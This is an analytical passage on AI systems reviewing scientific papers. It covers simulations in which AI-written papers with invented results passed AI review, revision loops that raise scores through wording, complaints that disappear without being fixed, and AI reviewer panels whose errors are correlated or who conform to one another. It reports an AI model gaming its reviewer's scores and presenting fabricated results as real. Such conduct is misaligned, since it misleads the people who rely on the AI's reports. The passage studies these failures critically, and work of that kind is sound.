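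The review agent used DeepSeek-R1 in every role. Three reviewers scored a paper from 1 to 10, a simulated author replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair added a score. A paper passed if the seven scores averaged at least 6. In one published example, the simulated author only promised future work in its replies. One reviewer still raised its score from 4 to 5, while writing that the remaining gaps had led to "a reduction in the overall rating".

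The first round included 100 human papers from ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and 100 AI-written papers based on the same keywords. DeepSeek-V3 then used the reviews to revise the papers that had failed and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total. In an earlier check on 100 ICLR submissions, the review agent matched 73.7% of the conference's decisions. That test was fairly easy because it left out papers with human scores between 4 and 6.

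The AI-written papers did much better in the first round.

| | Human papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score of the two on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Passed | 49% | 78% |

The averages differ by only 0.28 points, but this changed many decisions because many papers scored close to 6. On three of the topics, GPT-4o and a small Gemini 2.5 model also gave the AI-written papers higher averages, by 0.18 and 0.35 points, so the preference was not limited to DeepSeek judging its own text.

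All the AI-written papers had the same fatal flaw, invented results, and 78% of them passed. The reviewers could hardly have known this from the PDF, so this is another case of missing information. The flaw also makes the preference harder to explain, because invented results can be as clean and positive as the author likes. The reviewers may have been rewarding better-looking results rather than machine-written prose.

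### What people preferred

Li and colleagues checked the AI reviewers' preference by asking people to pick the better paper in the 15 pairs where the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written either paper. They chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

These percentages represent 17, 10 and 3 judgments. A split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25, even if all the judgments were independent), so the check doesn't establish that people preferred the human papers. It is better evidence that the AI reviewer was often wrong about these pairs, because the reviewer preferred the AI-written paper in all 15 and people agreed only a third of the time.

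Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps tends to pick out the papers that the reviewer overrated most, so people might have agreed with the reviewer more often on the other 85 pairs. Only 7 of the 13 judges had reviewed papers before, and 3 were co-authors of the study. The human papers were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed their figures and appendices to hide who wrote them.

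The models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, are also well behind current reviewers. There seems to be no exact replication of *LLM-REVal* with current models, but newer studies test parts of it.

### Is it machine writing that the reviewers like?

Li and colleagues attribute the preference partly to style. The AI-written papers were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, and both features correlated with higher scores across the 200 papers. This correlation is weak evidence, because any feature more common in the AI-written papers would correlate with higher scores, whatever caused the gap. In a better test, a language model polished the human papers without changing their content. Polishing 40% of the text raised their average score from 5.69 to 5.94.

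Larger studies of real papers found less favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and scored other papers 0.25 points higher. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced this 0.38-point gap to 0.10, which could be chance. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

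Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o had the same problem to a greater degree, giving almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer like that will seem to favour whichever group people rate lowest. But this can't explain the *LLM-REVal* result, because compressing the scores narrows the gap between two groups without putting the weaker one ahead.

At ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists, AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower scores on average than human-written ones, the opposite of the pattern in the simulation. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AiraXiv* that three AI reviewers read each of 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers before a human expert made the decision. The AI-generated papers scored lower among both accepted and rejected papers, and the experts accepted a smaller share of them (31.7% against 50.0%). AI reviewers evidently don't always prefer AI-written papers,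 though they may still overrate particular features of them.

Confident wording can raise the scores AI reviewers give a paper. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six AI reviewers scored both versions, and each gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. The effect on its decisions was large partly because its average score was almost exactly at the acceptance threshold. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

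Most of this seems to be a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Reviewers should judge the evidence, which was the same in every version, though one could argue that they should trust a heavily hedged claim less because the hedging suggests its authors doubt it.

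This bias is particularly bad for a pipeline that revises its papers. An author model that learns what raises its scores could start deleting "may" and "in our setting", even where a claim is inaccurate without them.

### Higher scores after revision

In *LLM-REVal*, the average score of rejected papers rose after revision, from 5.66 to 6.02 for the 35 human papers whose source files were available and from 5.79 to 6.09 for the 22 AI-written papers. Part of this increase would have happened without any revision, because some rejected papers scored low by chance and would tend to score higher when the same reviewer read them again.

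Scores from other models avoid this problem because those models were not used to decide which papers failed. Li and colleagues had three such models score the AI-written papers before and after the first revision.

| Reviewer | Original | First revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, which guided the revision | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
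| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

On average, the other three models' scores rose about a third as much as DeepSeek's. The rest of DeepSeek's increase probably came from luck and from changes that suited DeepSeek in particular. The other models had given the original papers average scores above 6, so DeepSeek's rejections may have depended on its own standards as much as on the papers.

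The team also checked whether the revisions had fixed the problems the reviewers raised. GPT-5 sorted the reviewers' complaints about the 22 papers into 133 that came up again after revision and 117 that did not. Two co-authors then compared the relevant passages for the 117 and agreed that 81 had improved. In the other 36 cases (31%), the complaint disappeared from the reviews without a clear improvement in the paper. A pipeline that treats a missing complaint as a solved problem would have been wrong in those cases.

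The published success rate is 46.6% (81 of 174 complaints), which excludes 56 complaints that rewriting could not fix. But the study's own counts leave 194 complaints after that exclusion (133 + 117 − 56), which would make the rate 41.8%. The excluded complaints included requests for new baselines and models, which are often the most important and which an agent that can only edit text cannot honestly satisfy.

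In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of them rejected, along with their code. Over five rounds, the agent ran new experiments and rewrote the papers. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions scored each draft, and its comments guided the next round. This reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system whose feedback the agent never saw, rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15.

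So more than half of the gain carried over to another reviewer, but using each paper's best revision inflates both figures. In the study of confident wording, four of the six reviewers' repeated scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With that much noise, the highest of five scores for equally good drafts would be about 0.6 points above their average. That could account for half of the first gain and most of the second. The papers probably did improve, since average scores also rose from round to round, but by less than the reported gains.

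Vats and colleagues also found that reviewer comments led to larger gains than a fixed instruction to self-review. But only the reviewer that wrote the comments scored that comparison, so some of the advantage could come from fitting that reviewer's scoring preferences.

By the researchers' count, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85.3%), such as missing baselines, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself (11.1%). The low second figure is reassuring in one respect, because the reviewer kept objecting when a paper lacked novelty, however much the agent improved the rest. The researchers looked up the 23 earlier papers cited in the remaining objections and found that all existed and supported the reviewer's point.

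### Human papers that never passed

Every AI-written paper in *LLM-REVal* had passed after two rounds of revision, while 5% of the human papers still failed after five. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and the Gemini model also gave these failing papers average scores below 6 in every version.

Li and colleagues argue that the AI reviewers undervalued good research, because ICLR's human reviewers had given the papers about 5 out of 10 and the conference had accepted one of them. This seems too generous to the papers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, human reviewers' scores for papers without detected AI help averaged 5.1 across all ICLR submissions and 6.5 among those accepted. So a score of 5 was typical of a paper that ICLR would reject, and the AI reviewers may have been right about most of these papers.

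More worryingly, the reviewers may be biased against a whole type of research. The low-scoring human papers were more often about subjects such as bias, risk and attacks on models. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts tended to score lower, while AI-written papers with more of them tended to score higher. The word list was crude, since it included words like "gap" and "challenging", which can appear in a paper on anything. If the effect is real, though, a pipeline using these reviewers would tend to drop projects that report problems.

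### Three reviewers at Agents4Science

At Agents4Science, the 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers, a panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed submissions, with each model scoring 253 papers from 1 to 6 under the same instructions (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The organisers had refined those instructions on past ICLR papers to make the AI scores correlate better with average human scores.

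| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two AI reviewers was 0.48, close to the 0.49 that Baumann and colleagues found with newer models. Correlation doesn't depend on how high a reviewer's scores are overall, so calibrating for correlation did not bring the reviewers' average scores closer together. If Gemini had given every paper two points more than GPT-5, their correlation would have been 1.

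A correlation of 0.48 also leaves much disagreement about individual papers. If two reviewers' scores both have standard deviation s and correlation r, then

standard deviation of the gap between their scores = s√(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.48, the standard deviation of the gap between the two reviewers' scores is 1.02s, about the same as that of either reviewer's scores. If s is one point, Gemini would score a paper 1.9 points above GPT-5 on average, but the gap would be three points or more for about one paper in seven.

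Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results. A large disagreement between AI reviewers could flag such a paper for a closer look.

The human experts scored only the 79 papers with an AI average of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. Their scores therefore can't show how many good papers the panel rejected, but they suggest that it overrated the ones it passed. Gemini could give no more than 6, and its scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average. If it scored nearly all of these papers above the expert, as its generous scoring suggests, the experts' average was at most about 3.3.

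The AI reviewers did catch real errors. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents, and one reviewer found a statistic that differed between the text and a table. To check the references, Bianchi and colleagues used a separate system that searched the web for each one. Only about 44% of the submissions had no references that the system flagged as suspicious.

### Choosing what to build on

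When a pipeline uses review scores to choose its next project, any bias in the scores also affects that choice. If it optimizes only for the largest gain in score per dollar, it could end up paying for cosmetic rewrites instead of better research. Baumann and colleagues spent about $0.25 on each purely cosmetic rewrite, while a full set of revisions with new experiments cost Vats and colleagues about $65 per paper.

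A cosmetic rewrite can serve as a control. For a sample of papers, the pipeline can make one version with new experiments and another with only the wording changed, then send both to a reviewer that did not guide the revision. The difference between the two versions' scores is a better estimate of what the experiments added. An outside AI reviewer may still favor the same features as the reviewer that guided the revision, so people should also read some of the pairs.

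Unlimited resubmission is also risky. If a bad paper has a 30% chance of passing on any one reading, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five more readings, even if nobody changes it. Giving the reviewer no memory prevents earlier scores from influencing it, but also means earlier complaints can be dropped without being fixed. The pipeline could keep the fresh reviewer for scoring and have a separate checker use the new code and logs to see whether the agent fixed each earlier complaint.

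The pipeline should also rerun the experiment behind an earlier result before starting a new project that depends on it. In the simulation, this would have exposed every AI-written paper that passed review, because none of them had an experiment to rerun.

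## Eight models as a full review committee

At a machine-learning conference, reviewers score a paper separately, read the authors' reply and discuss the paper, and then an area chair decides. Most tests of AI reviewers stop after the first stage. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, ran all four stages with AI reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, and compared the results with the judgments people had recorded at each stage. The eight models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). This range makes the panel a good test of whether mixing model families is enough to get independent opinions.

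### Eight models, at most three people

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites a similar result by Jiang and Ng, whose AI reviewer agreed with a single human as closely as two humans agreed with each other at ICLR 2025. Human agreement is a modest standard because two people reviewing the same paper agree so little.

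Wei and colleagues found that the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

These results are compatible because testing one reviewer at a time measures how large its errors are, but not whether other reviewers make the same ones. Suppose a model and a person make equally large errors, with variance s². Let the correlation between two models' errors be 0.4, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine LLM judges. The average of eight models' scores then has an error variance of s²(1 + 7 × 0.4)/8, or 0.475s². If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a quarter of the models', the number of people m who would do equally well is given by

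(1 + (m − 1) × 0.1) / m = 0.475, so m = 2.4

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, half that between the models' errors, m is 2.9. These inputs are invented, but they show that the published range can arise even when one model is as good as one person. With the first set of values, three models are worth 1.8 people, the next five add 0.6, and an unlimited number would be worth three people.

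The ICLR 2026 scores that Baumann and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. A model's scores matched a person's about as well as another person's did, but two models' scores matched each other much more closely. If eight models' scores were all as similar as those two models' scores, together they would predict another person's score about as well as two people's scores would.

A conference paper often gets three or four human reviews, so a panel equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers is close to a small committee, and probably far cheaper. The models added later contribute disappointingly little.

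### Why this is not the effective number of reviewers

The effective number of reviewers compares a panel with imaginary reviewers who are as accurate as its members but whose errors are unrelated. The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 compares the panel with actual people, who have their own accuracy and shared errors. In the example above, the eight models have an effective number of 2.1 in both cases. The human equivalent rises from 2.4 to 2.9 only because the people's errors become more alike, which makes each additional person less useful.

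The two measures can differ much more if models and people are not equally accurate. Suppose each model's error variance were a quarter of a person's, and people's errors were unrelated. The effective number would still be 2.1, but the panel would be as accurate as 8.4 people.

| Study | Panel | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 LLM judges | 2.2 | Similar judges with unrelated errors |
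| Hossain and colleagues | 10 LLM judges | 3.5 | Similar judges with unrelated errors |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 AI reviewers | 2.4–3.0 | Actual human reviewers |

The last row therefore can't be ranked against the other two. All three results do show a panel worth far less than its headcount.

### The weaknesses that no model raised

In Wei and colleagues' study, the models' pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In Kim and colleagues' study of journal papers, one AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human criticisms on average. If eight such reviewers missed criticisms independently, together they would miss only about 8% (0.731⁸). So either the models miss many of the same criticisms, or many human criticisms are ones that hardly any other reviewer would make.

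There is good evidence for the second explanation. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the claims of the two committees that reviewed the same papers at NeurIPS 2021. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims had even a loose match in the other committee's reviews, and about one in eight had an exact match. So one human committee missed about two thirds of what the other said. The eight models, with a miss rate of 33% to 47%, did rather well by that standard. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have matched points differently and a committee has fewer than eight members. But the models' miss rate does not by itself show that AI panels overlook more than people do.

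The models may also focus on the same parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* found that more than half of the weaknesses cited by language models came from appendix-related material, compared with less than 10% for human reviewers. The human reviewers concentrated on a paper's core ideas and cited more weaknesses from its first five pages. They often disputed how a paper framed its contribution, while the models seemed to accept the framing and focus on the numbers. Eight models that review this way could all miss the same objection to the main idea. A tester could easily check this by giving some of the models only the main text.

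### Correction and conformity

Wei and colleagues found that the AI reviewers' shared errors persisted in the later stages. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more alike but no more consistent with human assessments, Newsroom America reports.

Reviewers can easily converge without learning anything. Suppose three reviewers score a paper 4, 6 and 8, and each then moves halfway to the average. The new scores are 5, 6 and 7. The spread has halved, but the average is still 6, so the panel is as accurate as before. An area chair who takes close agreement as a sign of certainty would be more confident for no good reason.

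Whether convergence is useful depends on which reviewers change their scores and why. If seven reviewers give a paper a 7 and the eighth gives it a 3 because a proof is broken, the seven could check the proof and correct their scores downward, or the eighth could conform and raise its score to 6 because it is outnumbered. The scores end up close together either way, but in the second case they no longer reflect the broken proof.

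Human discussion doesn't reliably correct errors either. At NeurIPS 2021, it barely brought the two committees' average scores closer together. This makes the models' failure to move towards human ratings look less bad.

*AgentReview* (Jin et al., 2024), an earlier simulation, also found that reviewers converged. Its language-model agents played reviewers, authors and area chairs, and some reviewers had assigned traits such as bias or low commitment. After the rebuttal stage, the standard deviation of the reviewers' ratings fell by 27.2%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to social influence, or pressure to conform to the apparent majority view. The narrower spread can't establish that explanation, because reviewers persuaded by the same good argument would also move closer together.

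*AgentReview*'s other results are better evidence that agents can influence one another for the worse. When one reviewer was under-committed, commitment among all the reviewers fell by 18.7%. Biased reviewers reinforced one another's negative opinions, which lowered their ratings by 0.17 points and also affected other reviewers. Authors' rebuttals seem to have mattered less. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) leaves them out of its simulation and cites *AgentReview*'s finding that they play a limited role.

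*AgentReview* is now mainly of historical interest because its models were much weaker than those in the 2026 study. But its finding that reviewers conform to one another has held up in the newer study, where the reviewers came from eight model families.

### Why discussion may add little to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) offers a mathematical reason why debate among models may not help. It represents an agent's belief roughly as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball at random and gives the answer its colour stands for. It then reads the other agents' answers and adds a ball of the matching colour for each.

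Suppose every agent starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and reads five answers. On average, three of the five are right, so nine of the 15 balls now in its urn are for the right answer, which is still 60%. Chance may raise or lower the share in a particular debate, but the expected share stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Voting, by contrast, helps. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. Suppose they instead debate until all of them are certain of the same answer. The expected belief in the right answer is still 60%, so the group is right only 60% of the time and the benefit of voting is gone. This is an extreme case, but *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes the general point that debate can change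 the correlation between agents without systematically making them more accurate.

The theorem assumes that agents treat one another's answers as equally weighted votes, so it may not apply to a reviewer that checks a disputed equation. Hu and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, prove that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows one way this could happen. If agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. The second condition is harder for a reviewer panel to meet, since several models can be confident about the same mistake.

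Experiments support both sides. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate compared with a vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved over successive rounds. Debate also helped more when the agents' first answers left more room for improvement, which suggests that it depends on an agent proposing the right answer at the start. Discussion in a review panel can likewise spread an objection that one reviewer raised, but it is unlikely to produce one that all eight missed when they read the paper.

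### Nine area chairs and the same mistake

The last stage gives the clearest example of agreement on a wrong verdict, at least by the conference's standard. Nine AI area chairs read AI-written reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority rejected it. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

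The same models made the decisions in both conditions, so the difference must come from the reviews. Part of it may arise because the human reviews influenced the conference's decisions, as they did at ICLR 2026.

Even the 5.8% is high for nine judges. If each were wrong on a quarter of papers and their errors were unrelated, all nine would be wrong on about four papers in a million. Kohli found the same pattern on a simpler task, where all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of the nine area chairs' "errors" are probably close calls that another human committee would have decided differently. But a pipeline that skips further checks whenever its judges agree unanimously would skip them on the papers that all nine got wrong.

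Reading arguments seems to help people more than it helps AI judges. A team at the University of Buenos Aires tested 507 people and analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI systems, according to Ámbito's *Científicos de la UBA descubrieron una paradoja de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they watched a debate. AI judges did not improve consistently and sometimes did worse. An area chair also has to decide which of several arguments to believe.

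### Six attempts to fix the panel

Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, three of which are named in their abstract: diversifying the models, highlighting missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of the six both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though some may have done one or the other.

Adding a random number to each model's score is an easy but useless way to increase independence. For the eight models in the earlier example, each number could have the same variance as the original error (here 1).

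| | Original panel | With random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effective number of reviewers | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 0.475 | 0.600 |

The reviewers now disagree more, and the effective number rises by more than half. But the panel's average is less accurate, because all the shared errors remain and each reviewer has an extra error of its own. A remedy that makes reviewers answer more erratically would have the same effect.

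Diversifying the models can fail in this way if the new model differs mainly by being worse. It can also change how strict the panel is. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites a study by Lu and Yang in which a five-model panel ranked rejected ICLR 2026 papers in line with human ratings, but its absolute grade depended on which models were on the panel. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* finds that, in theory, diversity makes a right answer more likely to be present at the start, but the debate itself remains a martingale, meaning that it does not move the models toward the right answer on average.

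That may be enough for finding faults, since two models did better than one in GitHub's test of code review. GitHub's reviewers also work separately, so they can't talk one another out of a finding. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes how, in the two more expensive tiers, another AI reviewer then checks their findings and can open files outside the proposed change. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, and the checker found that another file already handled the problem. The checker's correction relied on new evidence, which discussion among reviewers of the same text does not provide.

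Adding more reviewers still brings diminishing returns. GitHub estimates that its tier with eight reviewers across three models caught 67% of issues, while its tier with three reviewers caught 61%. The median cost per review was $7.90 with eight reviewers and $1.18 with three. The company tested the two tiers on different sets of code changes, so the gap is only approximate.

Highlighting missed weaknesses addresses the panel's omissions more directly, but giving every reviewer the same hint also makes their reviews more alike. Even a correct hint may make the panel less independent as it makes it more accurate. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* examines a similar problem for human reviewers who receive an AI assessment. Two reviewers who see the same assessment can repeat its mistakes and investigate the same areas, so showing it to only one of them may give the editor more information.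 A pipeline could similarly give a hint to only half of its panel.

If the hint comes from human reviews of the same paper, an automated pipeline won't have it. A general list of commonly missed problems would be practical, but finding more weaknesses might not improve the scores, because reviewers would still have to decide how much each one matters.

Telling reviewers not to conform can keep a reviewer from dropping a sound objection just because the others disagree. But it can't make the panel more independent than it was in the first stage, when the reviewers' errors were already highly correlated. It may also lead reviewers to keep defending a mistaken objection after another reviewer has shown why it is wrong.

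### When the human verdict is the mistake

The study's main limitation is that it measures agreement with people. Newsroom America notes that the study's main measure of omissions gives no credit for concerns that only the AI reviewers raised. The measure could therefore miss much useful criticism, since the experts in Kim and colleagues' study fully endorsed nearly half of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made.

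Human reviewers also make wrong claims, and a panel loses credit for leaving these out. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* checked reviewers' claims against the papers and refuted 34.2% of those with a clear verdict. If that rate held here, a panel that raised every sound human criticism and no unsound ones would still appear to miss about a third of the human criticisms, which is the lower end of the range Wei and colleagues found. The 34.2% is probably too high here, because the check used the final versions of papers, and authors may have fixed some of the problems by then.

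That study also found that agreement between human committees did not make a criticism more reliable, which is relevant to panels of any kind. The refutation rates for claims made by both committees and claims made by only one differed by less than a percentage point.

The scores have the same problem. Suppose eight models notice a fatal flaw that the human reviewers missed, and all give the paper a 3 when the humans gave it a 7. The study would record eight identical errors, although the models were right. Some of the correlation between the models' "errors" could therefore come from models correctly noticing the same flaws.

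Measuring errors as distances from another person's score would also create a bias in the other direction. That person's own error would enter every measurement, making reviewers look somewhat correlated even if their errors were unrelated. If all the errors were equally large, two people with unrelated errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and two models with a true correlation of 0.4 would appear to have one of 0.7. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the models' errors may be more than two to four times as correlated as people's.

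Human opinion can't explain all of the overlap, because AI reviewers also miss the same planted errors. Planted errors would also allow a cleaner test of discussion. A tester could tell one of eight reviewers about a real flaw, give another a false objection that sounds equally plausible, and count how many of the other six adopt each one. The reviewers are conforming if both spread equally well, and checking the claims if only the real flaw spreads.
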